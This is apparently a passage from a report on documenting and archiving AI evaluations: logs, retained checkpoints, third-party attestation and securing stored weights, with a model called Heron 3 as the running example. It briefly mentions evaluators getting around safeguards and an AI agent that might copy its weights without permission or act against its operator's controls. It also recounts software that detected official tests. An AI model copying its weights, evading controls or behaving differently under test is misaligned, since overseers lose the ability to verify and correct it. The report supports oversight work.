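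GLP requires a final report to state who characterized the test item, and the third column applies this rule to each fact separately. An entry marked "unknown" is more useful than a blank, because a blank could also mean that the evaluator forgot to ask. STREAM has a similar rule for some criteria. For example, a report that gives no results under alternative test conditions can still earn the full point by explaining why.

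Some gaps in this record hardly matter. The evaluator counted the 14 refusals as failures. Even if all 14 attempts had succeeded, the score would have been 260 out of 600, or 43 per cent, still below the developer's limit.

The missing comparison with the released version is more serious. If the final three weeks of training raised the success rate by 9 points, the released model would reach the limit. Refusal training seems more likely to lower the score than to raise it, but nobody has checked. The decision is about the model that customers will get, but the record supports a conclusion only about the checkpoint at step 88,000.

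Heron 3's record would fully satisfy the Network's list. It would earn half a point on STREAM's criterion for model versions. The developer could get the other half by adding a sentence of reassurance, but would learn much more by running some of the tasks on the final version.

The precision could matter too, depending on who has the model. If the developer's archive contains 16-bit weights, someone who stole them might get slightly better results than the evaluator got from the 8-bit version. The evaluator couldn't have verified the precision from outside, because even specialised tests rarely distinguish an 8-bit copy from the original.

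### Keeping the logs

Transcripts let others investigate questions that the evaluators did not think of and that a summary would not answer. In its comment on the NIST draft, Princeton University describes using a language model to check transcripts of customer service agents against a set of rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the agents' overall scores would not have revealed.

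The Princeton researchers ran each task five times, and they want reports to include the variation between runs for every task. An agent that always fails the same three tasks is easier to manage than one that fails three different tasks each time, although both have the same average. Anyone with the logs can calculate the variation later, even if the original report gave only the average.

Storing logs costs very little. If each of the 600 attempts at the Heron 3 tasks used its full 20 million tokens, the total would be 12 billion. At about four characters per token, that is 48 gigabytes of text before compression, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

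The evaluator should also keep the tasks, the scoring code and the container image. McCaslin and colleagues point out, for example, that OpenAI changed a public set of questions about laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended when it tested o3. Anyone who repeated the test with the public version would have used different questions.

### Keeping the model

Finding out what a model would have done with a better scaffold or a larger budget requires keeping its weights, because old logs show only what it did.

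Anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights can keep a copy. Usually only the developer can keep a copy of a closed model, so an outside evaluator depends on the developer for access once the model is no longer available through the API. *Evaluation Cards* includes a voluntary field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, deprecated or replaced, but the field was empty throughout the collection.

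GLP requires a laboratory to keep a sample for as long as its quality permits evaluation. Model weights don't decay, so applied literally, this rule would require a developer to keep them forever. A better limit would be based on how long people rely on the result. If a developer cites a test of Heron 3 to justify the safeguards on Heron 4, it should keep the tested checkpoint of Heron 3 at least until Heron 4 is no longer in use. Keeping it for some time after that would also help, since people may discover a harmful behaviour only after a model has been withdrawn.

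The developer needs to keep only the checkpoints that support a published safety claim and those that customers or its own staff used widely. A long training run may produce hundreds of checkpoints, and most of them never leave the company's computers.

Weights are of little use if nobody can run them, so the archive must also include the tokenizer, chat template, system prompt and serving software, along with a few prompts and their original answers. If the developer restarts the model in five years and the new answers differ widely from the old ones, its staff will know that something is wrong with the setup. It makes sense to try restarting the model from the archive occasionally while the engineers who built the system are still around.

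Storage is again a minor expense. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Running it is much more expensive. Just holding the weights in memory would take 11 graphics processors with 192 gigabytes each, and a re-test might occupy them for days.

### Who may test it again

Some governments have negotiated their own access to models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes agreements between a US government testing centre within NIST and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow the centre to test models before release and after deployment. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

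If the developer has updated a model since it was first tested, a test after deployment measures the new version rather than the old checkpoint. To check its earlier result, the government would need the developer to have kept the old checkpoint and to be willing to run it. Agreements like these could, at little cost to the developer, include a promise to do both.

The US government has asked developers to preserve weights when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's rules or controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for dealing with such incidents during training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should preserve the weights and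 the training, evaluation and deployment environments to the extent that investigators need them.

This advice works only if someone notices the incident while the weights still exist. A developer that waits for an incident may already have deleted the checkpoint or changed the environment. GLP laboratories set aside their sample before they know whether anything will go wrong, and developers should likewise archive a checkpoint when the evaluation begins.

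### Secrets in the record

Developers have good reasons to keep some of these facts out of public reports. A description of how evaluators got around a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same. The Heron 3 scaffold is a hacking tool, because the evaluator used 280 tasks to make it better at breaking into servers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating which configuration the evaluators tested but withholding details that could enable misuse.

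McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. A report with such a statement loses no points for omitting the details. The statement tells the public that someone outside the company has seen the evidence, without revealing anything useful to criminals.

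The statement should be specific. Others can rely on "We compared the digest in this report with the tested files, and they matched" as evidence, but they learn very little from "we are satisfied with the developer's procedures". The third party may hesitate to criticise a company whose next model it hopes to test, so it helps if the law or a contract guarantees its access.

Most of the record doesn't need this treatment. Hashes and commit IDs don't reveal the weights or code they identify. The dates, the checkpoint label and the number of refusals are of almost no use to an attacker. A developer may not want competitors to know its numerical precision or its serving software, but it could share those privately.

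Leaving readers to trust the company has gone badly in other industries. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. Software in the cars detected official tests and reduced pollution during them. Regulators therefore tested real Volkswagens, but in a configuration that drivers never got on the road.

### The danger of stored weights

Every extra copy of a dangerous model is another copy that could be stolen. The archive might contain a version that never refuses, so a thief wouldn't need to remove the safeguards. In the practices they published in October, the US agencies also identify copying of weights as a particular concern, because an AI agent might do it without permission.

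This is a strong reason not to give copies to many evaluators, but a weak reason to delete the last copy. The developer already protects the weights of the models it sells, and an archive is easier to protect than a working service because it can stay encrypted and disconnected from any network. Regulators can keep the hash instead of a copy. If a dispute arises, they can watch the developer load the files and confirm that the hash matches, then run the tests themselves on the developer's computers.

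The risk may also shrink with time. If anyone can download a free model that is as capable as the old one, a criminal gains little by stealing the old one. The developer could then relax the old model's security, but it should first test the model with current scaffolds, which may reveal much more capability than the original evaluators found.

### How much is enough

Filling in a form like the 25-field Heron 3 record for every test would be tedious. *Evaluation Cards* argues that manual documentation has never caught on widely because it duplicates work, and therefore extracts facts from existing sources. McCaslin and colleagues are more optimistic, because many of the sample answers they wrote for their own criteria took only a few sentences.

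The effort put into record-keeping should match how the result will be used, as it does under GLP. Someone comparing two chatbots for office work needs the model names, the date, the settings and the logs. A developer that wants to show its model can't help make a weapon needs nearly every field, plus a retained checkpoint. If an early result is far below the level of concern, the evaluator can leave more entries unknown, provided that no plausible value for them would change the conclusion.

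The International Network leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first. It would be sensible to start with the raw logs, because they can't be recovered later. Once a provider has changed the model, nobody can recreate the original answers or find out which model name came with them. A developer can still look up a checkpoint label next year, and the evaluator can describe its scaffold later if it has saved the code.
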